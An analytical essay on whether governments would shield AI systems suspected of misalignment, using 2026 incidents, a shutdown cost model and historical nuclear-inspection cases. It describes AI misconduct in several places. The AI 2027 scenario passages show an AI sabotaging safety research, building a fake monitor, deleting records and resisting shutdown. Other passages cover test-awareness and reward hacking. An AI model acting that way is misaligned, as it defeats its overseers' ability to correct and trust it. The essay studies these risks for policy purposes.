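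Narayan called the agent's task benign, but the agent used methods nobody had intended, so the breach is evidence of misalignment in the sense used here. How damaging it would be in a dispute depends partly on whether it happened in testing, because the American government could dismiss a fault in a test more easily than the same fault in a product people were already using. Mint's wording places the breach in testing, while Narayan described what sounds like an ordinary research task.

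Neither Bloomberg's report nor Narayan's remarks mention any request from Australia to the US government, so they can't show whether the US government protected OpenAI or helped Australia. The case could count as shielding only if Australia made such a request and the US government refused it on security grounds. Australia might not need the US government's help, because OpenAI held the agent's records and could hand them over itself unless the US government forbade it.

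If Australia did want the American government to act, the UN norm on critical infrastructure and the customary duty to prevent serious harm abroad would be of little help, because the agent got into a statistics website and apparently took no patient records. It might be most useful for Australia to ask for the agent's logs, to check whether the damage was as limited as it appeared.

British ministers used the Australian breach mainly as a warning about Britain's own defences. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) had told Parliament on 7 September that agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In October he told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he did not ask the United States to restrict any particular system.

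Governments had more cause for complaint by the end of the year. The Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's work and pensions ministry all suffered AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to Agence France-Presse. These attacks are crimes by the people who carry them out, and the AI system may have done exactly what its user wanted. A state that complained would have a claim against the attackers, and perhaps against a developer with weak safeguards, but no evidence of misalignment.

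### The European Commission's requests for information

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can send a developer a binding request for information, which must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A company that doesn't comply, or gives false or incomplete answers, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission without waiting for a request.

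The Commission can therefore ask for records that AISI could get only if a company chose to share them. If an American company's AI agent broke into a European hospital's computer systems, for instance, the Commission could demand the company's account of the incident. The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and national-security interests in the information it receives, which weakens the argument that any answer would be unsafe.

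The European Commission sends a request of this kind to the company, and the host state has no formal part in it. If the company refuses on its own initiative, the dispute is a regulatory one and the Commission can fine the company. It would become a case of shielding if the Commission had evidence that the model was misaligned and the American government used its powers to stop the company from answering, for example by classifying the logs or treating them as controlled technology. The company would then face a fine in Europe for obeying American law, and might lobby the American government to let it comply with the request.

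Washington had already made clear that it opposed European regulation of American technology companies. In a memorandum of February 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against governments whose fines and rules he considered unfair to those companies. That August he threatened further tariffs, and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips, against countries that kept such rules or digital taxes. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States.

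These episodes all came before the Commission could enforce the rules on AI models, and none was a response to a complaint about a misaligned system. The reasons were mostly about money, fairness and free speech, so the episodes would not meet the condition that the host state give a security reason. However, the February memorandum also included the complaint that foreign rules exposed sensitive American information to regulators who might be hostile. An official could reuse that argument almost unchanged to keep an agent's logs from the Commission. The threat to withhold chips is also the kind of retaliation that the most severe form of shielding would involve. The American government made that threat over taxes and platform rules, where far less was at stake than in a dispute over a frontier system.

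### The debate over worldwide rules at the United Nations

At the General Assembly in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" between countries and called for a "single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Trump, who had met Burnham in New York that week, dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, saying such rules would destroy its potential.

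The administration already held this position before the summer's intrusions. A year earlier, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The administration held the same view after agents started breaking into other people's computers, which suggests that the incidents had not changed its mind about global rules. The refusal therefore can't be read as an attempt to protect the systems involved in those incidents.

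Trump's refusal does not meet most of the conditions for shielding. Burnham did not ask him to inspect, restrict or shut down any particular system, and presented no evidence against one. Trump objected that regulation would hold back a valuable technology, an argument about benefits and sovereignty more than about security. A government can reject a treaty it expects to be ineffective or unfair and still shut down a dangerous system at home. The Trump administration rejected worldwide rules in September and, by British accounts, readmitted British testers less than three weeks later. Its hostility to general rules did not reliably predict how it would answer a specific request from an ally.

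Rejecting a treaty affects later disputes, because a state with evidence against a foreign AI system must then rely on the host state's goodwill.

Burnham continued his efforts on 30 November, when he called for urgent international agreement and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he wanted the compact to secure, including human control over AI, openness about risks, and independent expert checks on how developers manage those risks. He cited a letter in which AISI said, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI's warning was about the direction of the whole field and did not identify a particular system for Washington to examine or switch off.

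He also took his concerns directly to the companies, speaking to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and planning to call OpenAI's Sam Altman. A government whose ally opposes global rules may find the companies more receptive than the ally, though the ally could tell them to stop cooperating.

Trump had softened his tone a little by then. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". He did not say that other countries could help monitor it.

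### Foreign demands on Chinese developers

The best-known foreign demands on a Chinese AI developer date from 2025 and concerned personal data. That January, Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek, whose chatbot had suddenly become popular, what it did with users' information. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found the answer completely inadequate and blocked the service. South Korea's regulator had more success with DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads there in February, changed its privacy policy, and returned to the app stores in April.

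In both cases the company answered, so the Chinese government did not have to decide whether to give anyone access. When several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices, China's foreign ministry denied that the government made companies collect data illegally and accused those governments of stretching the idea of national security. Neither regulator claimed that the model was pursuing goals of its own, so the cases provide little evidence of how Beijing would answer a complaint about misalignment.

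Foreign governments also have less need to ask Beijing for access as long as leading Chinese developers publish their models. In 2025, CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and evaluated them on its own computers. But a government that traced an intrusion to an agent in a Chinese data centre would still need the developer's logs, and Beijing's permission to see them.

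## Whether a government would protect a system it suspects

None of the disputes of 2026 forced a government to decide what to do about a system that its own officials suspected. The decision may seem easy, because an AI system that escapes its developer's control runs on computers in the host state and could get into the computer networks of that state's ministries as easily as any other state's. Even leaders who care only about their country's power should want to stop it, because they can't use a system they don't control against a rival. If this is right, the requesting states only have to show the host convincing evidence and don't need to appeal to its conscience or to international law.

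Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar point about the whole AI race in September 2026. He wrote that the idea of racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness ...", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But people have to internalize those stakes first. Self-interest leads to a shutdown only if the people in charge believe that losing control is likely enough, and bad enough, to outweigh what they would give up by stopping.

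### A simple model of the choice

The following model illustrates how likely loss of control would have to be before a self-interested government stopped a system. The model is not from a published study, and its numbers are arbitrary.

The host state must either keep the system running or stop it. If it keeps the system, it gains a benefit, B, and pays a cost, C, in foreign pressure such as sanctions. It also faces what it believes is a probability p of losing control of the system, which would cost it L. If it stops the system, it gives up B, and there is a probability q that a rival carries on with its own system, in which case the host loses D by falling behind. (B and C are amounts here, not the two complaining states of the earlier example.) The host keeps the system if

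$$pL + C < B + qD$$

which means that it stops once p rises above a threshold:

$$p^{*}=\frac{B+qD-C}{L}$$

Suppose that B is 10, q is 0.8, D is 40, C is 5 and L is 1,000. The host then keeps the system as long as it thinks the chance of losing control is below 3.7%, or about one in 27. The table shows how the threshold moves when only one value changes.

| Change to the starting values | Host's threshold |
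|---|---|
| No change | 3.7% |
| Foreign pressure is heavier (C = 20) | 2.2% |
| The rival would probably stop too (q = 0.1) | 0.9% |
| The host thinks losing control would cost much less (L = 100) | 37% |
| The host thinks falling behind is as bad as losing control (D = 1,000) | 80.5% |

With the starting values, the self-interest objection mostly succeeds. A government that saw a one-in-ten chance of losing control would stop the system, even if it disliked the foreigners asking it to. It would continue only if it held very different beliefs, such as those in the last two rows. If officials see loss of control as a bad accident with a harm of 100, they will accept a risk of up to 37%. If they think defeat by a rival would be just as bad as losing control, they will keep the system even when they expect to lose control of it.

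American officials do talk about D and q. In an interview described in Blaze Media's *Full pedal to the metal*, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States did not want to face China on a future battlefield with muskets against far more modern weapons. Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, asked Vance whether the government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He was talking about AI in general, not a suspected system, and he did not say the government would refuse to pause.

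The probability p is also smaller than the chance that the system is misaligned. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, the models were misaligned but did not stay out of control. Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that the system is misaligned, but give a misaligned system only a 5% chance of escaping their control. Then p is 3%, which is below the threshold, so they keep it. They could accept everything the requesting states say about the system's behaviour and still refuse to stop it.

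The calculation is different for the world as a whole. D cancels out because one state's loss from falling behind is another's gain. C also drops out, because foreign pressure matters here only as a way to change the host's decision. L grows because a system that nobody controls could harm every country. If L is 5,000 for the whole world, the world is better off stopping the system once p exceeds B/L, or 0.2%.

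When the probability is between 0.2% and 3.7%, the host and the rest of the world want different things even if they agree on all the evidence. At 1%, the host's expected loss from keeping the system is 15 (10 from losing control and 5 from foreign pressure), while its expected loss from stopping is 42, so it keeps the system. The world's expected loss from keeping the system is 50, against a benefit of 10. Foreign pressure would have to rise from 5 to more than 32 before the host gave way. If q fell to 0.1, the host would give way with no extra pressure. The requesting states might therefore achieve more by restraining the host's rival than by punishing the host.

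### What the model leaves out

A government that suspects a system can usually take measures short of stopping it, such as cutting its internet access, retraining it, or monitoring it more closely. These measures preserve most of the benefit and reduce the risk by an amount that nobody can measure well, which makes them attractive to a divided government. They may also be the right choice if the people applying them learn more about the system in the process.

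The formula also assumes that stopping the system removes the danger. If someone has copied the system, or a rival has stolen it, the host gives up the benefit and the danger remains. The rival's own system may also be dangerous. That danger doesn't affect the choice if the rival would keep running its system whatever the host did. But if the host's example persuades the rival to stop, the host escapes both dangers, and the formula includes only one.

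A government can always wait another month for better evidence before deciding what to do about a system it suspects. Waiting does little harm if clear warnings come before control is lost. If they don't, the government will lose its chance to decide while it is still waiting.

Many people would also deny that D cancels out. An American may think that Chinese dominance would be a disaster for everyone, and a Chinese official may think the same about American dominance. Each would then believe that keeping their own country from falling behind is also in the world's interest.

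Finally, no single person adds up these losses. An official who stops a useful system has to answer for the lost benefit at once, but nobody will ever know whether the decision prevented a disaster. The official's interests can therefore differ from the state's. Governments have sometimes greatly harmed their own people by keeping dangerous technologies secret.

### How reliance changes the calculation

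The American armed forces have quickly come to rely on frontier systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now run on classified networks and that agents built by staff may work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. The NSA reportedly uses limited-release models to search for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems.

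Reliance of this kind raises B, because a government that shuts a system down also loses the work its staff did with it. If B rises from 10 to 40, the threshold in the model rises from 3.7% to 6.7%. But a system inside classified networks could also do much more damage if it worked against its operators. If L doubles to 2,000 at the same time, the threshold falls to 3.35%, slightly below where it started. A careful official would therefore become more cautious as well as more attached as reliance grew. However, officials see the benefit every working day, while they see the possible loss only if someone has written a risk assessment.

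The Pentagon's leaders have already stated a general preference for accepting imperfect alignment over moving too slowly. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. The Decoder reports that the Navy has since adopted the same trade-off as part of a "Wartime Approach", in which officials assess risks as if the country were already at war.

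In the model's terms, Hegseth was claiming that qD is larger than pL. But he was writing about how fast to adopt AI, and it isn't clear what he meant by alignment. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the strategy doesn't define the word. The department's AI office defines it as a measure of whether a model's behaviour represents human preferences or values, which covers an offensive chatbot as well as an agent that evades its operators. Hegseth did not say that he would keep a system he suspected of escaping control, though an official who wanted to keep one could quote him.

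*Off Target* mostly explains why the armed forces should care about alignment for their own sake. CNAS argues that, until recently, they held back from giving AI important tasks because it wasn't capable enough. As systems improve, the limit will be whether commanders can trust them, and the country with reliable systems will have the advantage. This supports the self-interest objection, because a system that pursues the wrong goal may be of little use to an army, or may even harm it.

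Armies learn from failures they can see. In 1991 a software error in the timing system of an American Patriot battery stopped it from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Failures like this led to decades of investment in testing. Misalignment is harder to catch because, as CNAS explains, a system can pass its tests when the wrong goal happens to produce the right behaviour. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a robot arm to grasp an object. The arm learned to hold itself between the object and the camera, so the people watching through the camera thought it had grasped the object.

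Some models also recognise when they are being tested. In some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that this might be a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, it misbehaved more. A government that relies on such tests will probably underestimate p.

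CNAS suggests that misalignment may be more likely in military use than elsewhere. War puts systems in situations they weren't trained for, and the enemy tries to create more of them. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, but intelligence work needs secrecy and deception, and combat needs force. A military model would have to learn to deceive only when authorised. These conjectures are reasonable, but the paper acknowledges that there is little research on whether military settings make models behave worse. It also reports that misbehaviour had so far been more severe in experiments than in real use, although the paper came out four months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

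The officials who judge a system's risk may be the ones who promoted it. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael thinks the Pentagon has used too little AI and should now spread it rapidly through the whole department. Michael is also due to build the Super Intelligence Force's early-warning system for breaches. The NSA, whose director decides which models qualify for government review, reportedly uses such models in its own work. Nothing suggests that Michael or the NSA has hidden a fault, and people who use a system every day may be the first to notice one. But someone who has spent a year persuading colleagues to adopt a system will find it easier to call the evidence against it weak than to tell them to stop using it.

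The conflict of interest would be worse if the government built the system itself. The officials in charge would own the system, assess its safety and defend it abroad, with no separate company to raise the alarm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the possibility of such a government project in the United States and proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work.)

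Even impartial officials need evidence, and most of it comes from the developer or from AI systems, as it did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Suppose the true risk is 6%, but the evidence shows only half of that. Officials then estimate 3% and keep the system, although by their own values a 6% risk is enough reason to stop it.

CNAS therefore recommends that the government learn to test models without relying only on developers' claims, and that agencies buy from at least two independent developers so that one model can check another. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. CNAS warns that if agencies punish developers whenever such text appears, developers may train their models to stop writing it, which would hide the problem without solving it.

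Pistillo and colleagues, from the safety group Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, want agencies to treat models as they treat staff with access to secrets. Most American rules on such "insider risk" refer to a person, so they may not cover an AI model with the same access. Under the proposal, agencies would test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it constantly, and decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies it. An official could then suspend a model's access during a review without first proving that it should be shut down permanently.

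Having a routine to follow would probably make it easier for an official to act early. The agency would still lose more by suspending a model than by suspending an analyst, because it may lose every copy of the model at once, while its other analysts could keep working.

People who work in AI security are also used to looking for threats from abroad. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what work in AI security was most important. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets came first. A framework for managing the risks of autonomous agents came tenth, although rules on what agents may do came third, so the group did not ignore the danger from the systems themselves. A government that followed this order would have good defences against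 foreign intruders before it had a settled way to deal with a suspect system of its own.

### The committee's vote in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a government facing this choice is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. It cannot show what a real government would do, but it describes the decision in unusual detail.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. Its researchers notice that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research with random noise added, as if the system had been quietly sabotaging the work. Tools that read its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its tasks require. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, but together they look bad.

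A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo in October 2027. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue system, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them in demanding a pause. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed. The committee decides by six votes to four, and the story has a separate ending for each possible decision.

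Both endings follow from much the same facts. The committee debates p and qD and hardly discusses the foreign demands, so C is close to zero. When the committee votes to slow down, it does so because of public anger and its own fear of the system.

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and prevents that evidence from appearing. It also builds a fake instrument that reports harmless thoughts. Later the Chinese leader becomes frightened of misaligned AI and offers large concessions for a treaty. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop when he is winning, and he sides with them.

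In the model, an offer like that should lower q and make a shutdown much easier. It has no effect in the story because the committee no longer believes in the danger, so its estimate of p is close to zero. The president also wants to win. The formula counts only the loss from falling behind, so it understates the temptation for a state that is ahead.

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 before shutting it down. It locks the shared memory through which the copies communicate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They put the same questions to isolated copies, which contradict one another. The company then shuts the system down. The restriction sacrifices little and helps produce the evidence for a shutdown that the committee would not have ordered earlier. However, the slowdown lets DeepCent catch up.

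The story has several weaknesses as a guide to real decisions. The committee votes six to four in both endings, which suggests that the scenario's writers thought the outcome was close, so citing only the ending in which the committee continues would misrepresent the story. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, told Douthat in another interview that it was "just one particular scenario", a best guess, and that he already thought 2028 more likely than 2027. The story also allows only weeks for the decision. A government with a year to investigate might learn much more about the system, though it could also become dependent on it in that time.

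*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later story written with the AI Futures Project's team, changes two of the assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists when it expects a shutdown. It lets Chinese spies steal a copy of it and deletes the most incriminating records of its behaviour. The president orders Agent-4 and a competitor's system, Elara-3, to test each other. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the White House decides that it cannot run a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and terminates Agent-4.

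This is the more hopeful story about governments, and the presence of a competing system explains much of the difference. The president still has Elara-3 when he stops Agent-4, so he gives up less than he would have in the original story. Even so, within weeks the United States has fallen behind China, which has benefited from the stolen copy. Chinese experts, who rely on an AI system that secretly cooperates with Agent-4, are inclined to believe that Washington condemned Agent-4 for refusing to support American dominance. A rival might be just as suspicious of a real government's reason for stopping its best system.

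### The security dilemma and its critics

Both stories assume that a close rival makes it harder to stop. The political scientist Robert Jervis's classic explanation of such rivalries is the *security dilemma*. When one state tries to make itself safer, others may feel less safe, because they cannot tell whether it is preparing to defend itself or to attack. They respond by arming, which confirms the first state's fears.

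*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on what this means for AI. Sarah Kreps thinks AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily see progress that lies in code, data and private computers.

Shielding would add to the uncertainty. When a host state turns inspectors away, other governments can't tell whether it is guarding trade secrets, hiding a fault or preparing a weapon. If they assume the worst and speed up their own programmes, the host will conclude that nobody else would have stopped anyway. It is just as hard for the host to tell whether a request for inspection is a genuine safety check or an attempt at espionage, since both could be worded the same way.

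Two rival governments may both carry on or both stop, depending only on what each expects the other to do. In this example, each has a suspect system and the starting values from the model, and puts its own chance of losing control at 2%. If each expects the other to carry on (q = 0.8), the threshold is 3.7%, so both carry on, as expected. If each expects the other to stop (q = 0.1), the threshold is 0.9%, so both stop, again as expected.

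Kreps concludes that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, and that moving through it quickly and openly might be safer. She assumes that governments can see at least some test results and the scale of each other's training. A state that shields its system withholds some of that information, so her argument does not support racing in secret. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did, and that outside testing before release had become shorter. If he is right, racing raises the chance of losing control and leaves less time to measure that risk.

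James Fearon thinks people overstate what a country could lose by falling behind. He argues that even with AGI, no state could count on destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or on building a perfect defence against them. The rival could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons, and the attacker could never test its plan properly. A nuclear power that fell behind could therefore still deter an invasion, so on Fearon's account it has little reason to fear for the state's survival, though its government might still fear losing wealth or influence. If D is 10 instead of 40, the threshold in the model drops from 3.7% to 1.3%.

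Fearon's argument may not affect what governments do. Karl Mueller, also in the RAND collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A leader who wrongly thinks that second place means defeat will act on that belief. Fearon's argument can help the requesting states only if it persuades the host's leaders, and Vance's remark about muskets suggests that some of them would not be easily persuaded.

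Another reason to doubt the pessimists is that leaders may stop after a clear warning, as the president does in the second story. The AI Futures Project doesn't treat the race as unstoppable, and in July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The June directive against Fable is some evidence that leaders would stop, although officials feared misuse rather than the system's own goals. OpenAI shut down its own models after the Hugging Face intrusion, so the government never had to order it to.

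One official may see a clear warning where another sees an ordinary accident. In the second story, a system removes a safety check that it knows might matter, and four hospital patients die as a result. Its developer withdraws it and Congress requires more testing, but the companies keep building more capable systems. A real government could respond the same way, removing the product that did the harm but leaving its successor alone.

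The timing of a warning may matter as much as its clarity. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay by a self-described non-expert in government, argues that states are unlikely to recognise the dangers of AGI at once but will want to control it when they see it as a route to power. If so, officials in the model would raise their estimates of B and D before they took p and L seriously. A modest warning about a new system that few people use might therefore lead to a shutdown more easily than a stronger warning that comes after the army depends on the system.

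## Weapons programmes defended against inspectors

States have been obstructing weapons inspectors since the 1960s, and archives and agency reports now show how they did it and what consequences they faced. These cases can be compared by what the inspectors asked for, how the state restricted them, what pressure followed and what became of the programme. None is an example of shielding in the sense used here, because the weapons were under their owners' control.

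### Israel and the visits to Dimona

Late in 1960 the United States discovered that Israel was building a nuclear reactor near Dimona, in the Negev Desert. An American intelligence report that December linked the reactor to producing plutonium for weapons, according to Ynetnews' *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb*. Later American reports, however, treated the matter as unresolved until the end of the decade. Israel's leaders said the reactor was for peaceful purposes. No treaty obliged them to open it to foreigners, so the Americans needed their permission to visit.

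American scientists visited Israel's reactor in 1961 and 1962 on what History News Network's *Concerned About Nuclear Weapons Potential, John F. Kennedy Pushed for Inspection* calls "stage-managed tours". In April 1963 President Kennedy demanded visits twice a year. The National Security Archive (2019), an American institute that publishes declassified documents, describes a State Department memorandum explaining that he did so because Israel could otherwise unload the reactor's fuel every six months to get as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible.

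Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion did not refuse, but wrote back about a new military union of Egypt, Syria and Iraq, warned of another Holocaust and asked for a security guarantee. Kennedy refused because he thought a guarantee would damage relations with the Arab states. In June he wrote that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if he could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver the letter, so his successor, Levi Eshkol, received a nearly identical one in July. Eshkol took more than six weeks to answer. He accepted regular visits in principle but did not commit to two a year.

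American scientists visited Dimona once a year from 1964 to 1969, and Israel largely set the terms. In 1965 Eshkol rejected the proposed American guidelines and gave the visitors one day instead of the two they requested, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* reports that the scientists found no evidence of weapons work in 1964 or 1965 but thought regular inspections essential. An official at the US Atomic Energy Commission had warned in 1963 that visitors who could not see the plant's internal records could not rule out military use. The scientists also never saw Israel's underground plant for separating plutonium, which Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, revealed to a British newspaper in 1986.

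A limited inspection of this kind can be worse than none. President Johnson wanted to assure Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that the visits had shown Dimona to be peaceful, but Eshkol objected because he preferred to keep Nasser guessing. The American government was ready to vouch for a programme that would produce a bomb within a few years. State A could get a similar endorsement by letting experts from B spend a day with a well-behaved version of its system.

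When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, officials at the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA believed that Israel had nuclear weapons or soon would. According to History News Network, they discussed delaying the Phantom jets that Washington had already agreed to sell Israel. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in a memorandum, later made public, that the Israelis had "persistently deceived us" about the programme, JTA reported. According to Burr and Cohen (2014), almost all senior officials agreed about the threat, but Nixon overrode them.

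President Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir in September 1969. No single document records what they agreed (The Washington Times, 2009), but historians have pieced together the main terms. Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to disarm or to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. Cohen and Burr (2006) point out in *Israel crosses the threshold* that it was not yet certain that enough states would ratify the treaty, and an openly nuclear Israel would have made that harder. The American inspection visits to Israel's Dimona reactor also ended.

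The United States had insisted on inspections, but it began protecting Israel's nuclear programme once the bomb existed and Israel had promised to keep quiet about it. A requesting state allied with A might likewise come to protect A's AI system.

### Iraq's obstruction after disarming

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. Trade sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission had the right to go anywhere in the country, a much stronger mandate than the American visitors to Dimona had.

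Iraq obstructed inspectors from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with equipment for enriching uranium. In September Iraqi guards held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. But that summer Iraq also secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had been hiding, along with many of the records. It did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995, the year Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

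In the later 1990s Iraq and the inspectors argued over access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the number of Americans on their teams. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not return until November 2002. They had found no banned stockpiles when an American-led coalition invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the coalition, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991, so it had little left to hide for most of the years in which it obstructed inspectors.

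Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had kept inspectors out because he worried more about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was than about American punishment. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) gives an explanation that depends less on deliberate choice. Whenever Iraq admitted an old lie to show that it had become honest, the inspectors grew more suspicious of everything else it had said. Lower-level officials also failed to carry out orders to cooperate. Iraq had good reason to distrust the inspectors too, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services.

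Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence that a state is hiding a misaligned system. A might turn B's experts away to hide that its system is less capable than rivals think, or because it expects some of the experts to be spies. Iraq also shows the danger of secretly destroying what inspectors are looking for. If a developer in A deleted a misaligned system and all its logs, A could truthfully say that the system was gone but could not prove it.

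### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea began accepting full IAEA inspections under the NPT in 1992. It declared having separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. The agency also had American satellite photographs of two sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste, and the waste might reveal how much plutonium North Korea had really made. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to both sites through a *special inspection*, a procedure for places that a state has not declared.

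North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. In March it announced that it would leave the treaty, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements they needed, which destroyed the other main evidence of its past production.

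The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor site, then negotiated. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In exchange, the United States promised to arrange for two power reactors, and for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. North Korea could put off the special inspection until the reactor project was well advanced, and the inspection never took place. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

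The agency's demand had nearly driven North Korea out of the treaty within weeks, while the bargain stopped plutonium production at the known plants for eight years. But the United States got the freeze by setting aside the inspectors' original question. B and C could face a similar choice if A offered to suspend its system on condition that nobody examined what the system had already done.

### Iran before and after the strikes of June 2025

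The IAEA has been investigating undeclared nuclear material and sites in Iran for over two decades (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). In May 2025 the agency reported that Iran had violated its inspection agreement, but it found no evidence of an illicit programme still under way (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*). On 12 June the agency's board formally found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

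Iran then passed a law suspending its cooperation with the agency, citing safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). But in September 2025 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement with Iran's foreign minister in Cairo on how inspections would resume, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to his statement to the board (IAEA, 2025). When the board passed another resolution on 20 November, Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

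The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) quotes Iran as writing in February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Grossi maintained that a state may not suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February.

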